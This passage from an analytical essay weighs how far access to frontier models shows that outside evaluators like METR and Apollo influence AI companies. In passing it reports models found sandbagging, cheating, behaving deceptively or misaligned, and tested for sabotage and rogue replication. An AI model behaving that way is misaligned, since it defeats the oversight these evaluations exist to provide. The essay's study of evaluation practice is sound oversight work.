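| Apollo team inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Limited internal access | Four months planned | Apollo may describe the limits | Narrowed the pilot, according to Apollo |

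The first 11 rows cover tests of a model before its release. There is no good public evidence that the evaluator changed the model or the launch date in any of them. The two clear changes came from reviews, in which METR read a company's drafts and sent back written objections.

A change is much easier to trace after a review than after a test, so we can't conclude that reviews work and tests don't. Companies may have acted on some test scores without anyone outside noticing. Still, in the public record, how much access an evaluator gets to a model is a poor guide to whether the company changes anything.

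### The 20-day norm

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most kinds of serious risk and most test methods. That covers designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. Companies that sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators adequate time on the same basis as their own teams.

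AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, in a line quoted by miclchen. According to METR's *Careers* page, METR contributed to AEF-1, so this norm comes partly from people who would benefit from longer windows, but the EU figure is the same.

Most of the cases fall well short of the 20-business-day norm. METR had about five business days each with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, at most 15 with o3, and about ten each with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo had about five with Sonnet 4.5 and at most eight with Opus 4.6. GPT-5 is the only pre-release test with known dates that could have met the norm. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but its work took three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the release. The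 Frontier Risk Report also had a window of about 20 business days, but METR deliberately did not tie it to any release.

Judging the early tests by a norm that nobody had yet published would be unfair. Opus 5.5 is a better case, because METR evaluated it in September 2026, after the EU had begun enforcing its rules, and still got only half of the 20 days. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke a rule, because the Code offers the 20 days only as an example and METR was answering a narrow question largely from Anthropic's own data.

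Other testers, including government ones, got no more time. According to miclchen, the UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about a week with each. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. So companies don't seem to single out METR and Apollo for short testing periods, but neither evaluator has had unusually long ones.

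The longest reported testing windows went to testers the companies did not name. In a comparison of eight companies, Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's longest window was between three and five weeks and that xAI's, according to its survey response, was more than five. If xAI's answer is accurate, an evaluator had more time with Grok 4 before its release than METR had with any model in the table. Donors could not treat that as proof of the evaluator's influence, because the public doesn't know who it was or what it found.

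Even 20 days of access would not give an evaluator influence if the results arrived too late. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release and gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that release. A company that has already set a launch date can correct a paragraph in six days but can hardly retrain a model. For donors judging influence, the time between the findings and the launch matters more than the length of the testing window, but evaluators rarely report that time directly.

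### How deep the access went

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026, separates what evaluators get into access to the model, information about the model and time, and combines these into three levels. Black-box access to the model lets testers send in text and read what comes back. Grey-box access also lets them do things such as fine-tune the model or see the probabilities behind its word choices. White-box access lets them inspect and change the model's internal workings.

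| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the reasoning text and a version without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

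Judged this way, even the better cases look modest. Access to the raw reasoning and the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol counts only as black-box access, which belongs to the lowest level.

Evaluators sometimes had little information too. In a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2026), METR noted in its report on o3 that it had "limited access to information about the model" that mattered for interpreting the results. Other kinds of access cannot easily make up for missing information. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra information is less useful when evaluators have no time to use it, and that some hidden faults are very hard to find without white-box access, however much a company discloses.

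The last column of the table bears most directly on influence. Charnock and colleagues think the deepest access might be suitable when a release decision depends on an evaluation. They found no sign that any outside evaluator had yet tested a company's closed model with white-box access. A company that meant to let METR or Apollo decide whether it released a model would probably give them more than two weeks of black-box access. The access companies gave fits better with wanting a useful second opinion.

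The three levels don't cover who controls the report, though this matters just as much to a donor. A company could give an evaluator everything on the AL3 list and still veto what the evaluator wrote.

### Other reasons to grant access

A company that acts on an evaluator's advice will usually give that evaluator access. But companies also have reasons to give access that are unrelated to taking advice, and the more common those reasons are, the weaker access is as evidence of influence.

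Reputation is the most obvious reason for a company to give outside testers access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group for the largest AI developers, wrote that third-party assessments may help build confidence in safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise. A company can gain some of that confidence by naming a respected tester in its system card, whatever it does with the findings. Reputation could explain why Anthropic told customers in its launch post for Opus 5.5 that METR had tested the model, but it doesn't explain why Google DeepMind and xAI used testers they didn't name.

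Companies may also want skilled work at a low price. METR charges nothing, so its donors pay for specialists whom a company would otherwise have to hire. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* said that philanthropy fills a gap in funding for such work, but unpredictably and insufficiently, and proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund instead. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, and Apollo generally charges market rates, so this explanation fits METR best. Even when the testing is free, the company's own staff have to set up secure access and answer questions.

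Even if a company grants access to get cheap labour, the evaluator may still influence it, because a company that wants the work for its own purposes will probably use the results. OpenAI asked for outside reviews of its gpt-oss tests because few organisations had the expertise, and it then adopted about half of METR's recommendations. A company that only wants to use the evaluator's name has much less reason to read the report.

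Legal duties explain little of the early access but more of what companies do now. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice as a way to meet this duty, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

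Signatories of the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They are also exempt if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. METR takes no fees, but it uses the companies' free tokens, and some of its agreements have let companies block publication. Regulators may eventually have to decide whether METR legally meets this definition.

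American law is weaker. The laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and makes government bodies responsible for verifying it, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). In September 2026 California's governor signed further laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). No state yet requires independent testing. Massachusetts could be the first, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). Its Senate passed such a requirement in July as part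 of an economic development bill, but the House version has no AI provisions, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

No law required OpenAI to let ARC Evals test GPT-4 in 2023. For a test in late 2026, a donor has to consider that the company may have granted access partly to meet its obligations under the Code or to keep the public pledges it made that autumn. As access becomes compulsory, it will be weaker evidence that a company wants the evaluator's advice. Compulsory access may also give evaluators more power, because a company that needs an evaluator by law can't refuse every demand for better terms.

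Finally, somebody else would often have tested the model anyway. GPT-5 would still have had plenty of testing before its release without METR. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside organisations that tested it: METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft's red team, though Microsoft is not really an outsider because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

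It would not have had the same testing, though, because most of the nine looked at biology, hacking or ways around the model's safeguards. METR tested for automated AI research, rogue replication and sabotage, and Apollo tested for covert and deceptive behaviour. For other models the overlap was greater. The UK AI Security Institute looked for misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside Apollo and, like METR, found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol. Donors should ask whether anyone else was studying the same question, since an evaluator makes much less difference when a government institute would have reported the same thing.

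### Findings without a company's help

METR needed no access for some of its findings. It lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, marking 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three, published between February and June 2025, cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

The two groups can't be fairly compared on quality, because METR chose the independent cases from models that were already public. Once a model is released, METR can run the same software tasks on it and publish the results without approval. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's terms also allow this if the evaluator works independently. So for time horizons, pre-release access mostly lets METR get the number a few weeks earlier.

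Some other findings required access. An ordinary customer could not have searched GPT-5's raw reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, as METR did. A donor who values those findings is right to value the access that made them possible. But the findings don't by themselves show influence, because a company can read them and do nothing.

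### How much to update

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% belief is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the evaluator has influence ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

Suppose a donor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an evaluator changes what a company does. The other figures below are invented for illustration, because nobody has lists of evaluators known to be influential and evaluators known not to be.

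| Evidence | How often in influential cases | How often in other cases | Ratio | New odds | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company gave access | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| The company made a documented change after advice, and seldom makes such changes unprompted | 40% | 4% | 10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| The company made a documented change after advice, but might well have made it anyway | 40% | 13% | About 3.1 | 0.77 | About 43% |

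Each row starts again from 20%. A company can rarely follow an evaluator's advice without having given it some access, so the evidence from documented changes already includes the evidence from access. Multiplying the first row by the second would count the access twice.

Access raises the donor's belief that an evaluator is influential only from 20% to 27%, because uninfluential evaluators usually have access too. Even if every influential evaluator had access, instead of 90% of them, the belief would rise only to 29%. With the 90% figure unchanged, the belief would rise to 43% if only 30% of uninfluential evaluators had access, and it would stay at 20% if 90% of them did.

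How far access should raise the estimate therefore depends mostly on how likely a company that doesn't listen would be to grant it. Donors tend to skip this question and ask only about companies that do listen, which are obviously very likely to grant access. Reputation, free expert labour and the Code of Practice all make companies that don't listen more likely to grant it too. For METR and Apollo, two of the best-known names in the field, 60% may well be too low a figure for those companies by late 2026. At 80%, access would raise the estimated probability that a company listens only to 22%.

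The same is true of documented changes. In the second and third rows, an influential evaluator has a 40% chance of seeing a documented change, which leaves room for influence that never becomes public. Raising the chance that an uninfluential evaluator sees one from 4% to 13% lowers the estimated probability of influence from 71% to 43%, though in both cases most uninfluential evaluators would never see such a change.

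METR's review of the gpt-oss tests belongs near the 4% row because OpenAI said the assessors' feedback had changed its process. The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report belongs there too, because within three weeks Anthropic rewrote the passages METR had criticised. By September 2026, Anthropic was giving METR more of the information it had asked for in June, but Anthropic may have planned this anyway, so a 13% chance of it happening without METR seems more reasonable. The repair of Claude Opus 4 is even weaker evidence of influence. Anthropic had every reason to restore a missing dataset, and the chance that it would have done so without Apollo is much higher than 13%.

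These changes mostly concern tests, documents and access. A company that rewrites a paragraph at METR's request may be no more likely to postpone a launch, so a donor who cares about launches should start with a separate estimate of influence over them. No public case gives a reason to raise that estimate.

In most of the tests in the first table, the evaluator had access but no change was documented. The same figures can be used to estimate influence in these cases. If documented changes happen only where there is access, 50% of influential cases have access without a documented change (90% minus 40%). Among other cases, the share is 56% using the 4% figure or 47% using the 13% figure. The updated estimate of influence is then 18% or 21%, respectively. A donor who hears only that METR tested a model should raise their estimate to 27%, and one who also learns that no change was documented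 should return to about where they started.

Repeated tests are not independent evidence, because whatever led a company to invite METR the first time, such as the value of its name, probably led to the next invitation too. Five system cards that name METR are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one. Treating five tests as independent, at a ratio of 1.5 each, would wrongly raise the belief from 20% to 65%.

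### The opposite mistake

A donor would be going too far to treat access as worthless or as a sign that a company has captured the evaluator, though the worry about capture has some basis. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, as METR admitted about its Frontier Risk Report. If evaluators are often gentle for this reason, deeper access could make them better informed but less useful.

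The known cases show little sign that evaluators softened their conclusions, though outsiders can't see what they left out. Apollo advised against releasing a snapshot of Opus 4, refused to assess Opus 4.6, and publicly complained about its pilot at OpenAI while it was still under way. METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. In each case, the company could have cut off the evaluator's access.

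Comparing METR's partnership reports with its independent ones wouldn't settle this, because the independent reports cover weaker models from developers that METR has no working relationship with, so a harsher tone could reflect the difference in models. A better check would be for an evaluator, before the company sees the draft, to list the conclusions it intends to publish and give that list to someone with no stake in the relationship.

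An evaluator can also have influence without access. METR's broadest claim to have changed company behaviour doesn't rest on testing. It says that it helped propose frontier safety policies, which began with Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and that most major developers have now adopted them. In February 2025, METR listed policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but its list of evaluation reports includes no model from Microsoft or G42.

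METR doesn't deserve all the credit for this, and a policy that a company writes for itself can be vague or easy to change. But the idea spread to companies whose models METR has never publicly tested, and a donor who looked only at access would have missed that.

Access may also come to depend less on a company's goodwill. The AI Office can commission independent evaluations of a model, and METR already gives it technical help under a contract. An evaluator that works for a regulator can test a model without the developer's invitation, and the developer has to take its findings seriously because the regulator can impose a fine.

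Confidentiality may hide some influence. The rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) cover its relationships with companies and its policy work as well as its access to models, so METR could have persuaded a company to drop a plan and be unable to say so. This possibility is a reason to keep the starting estimate of an evaluator's influence above zero, but not to raise it for one evaluator over another, because any evaluator could claim the same.
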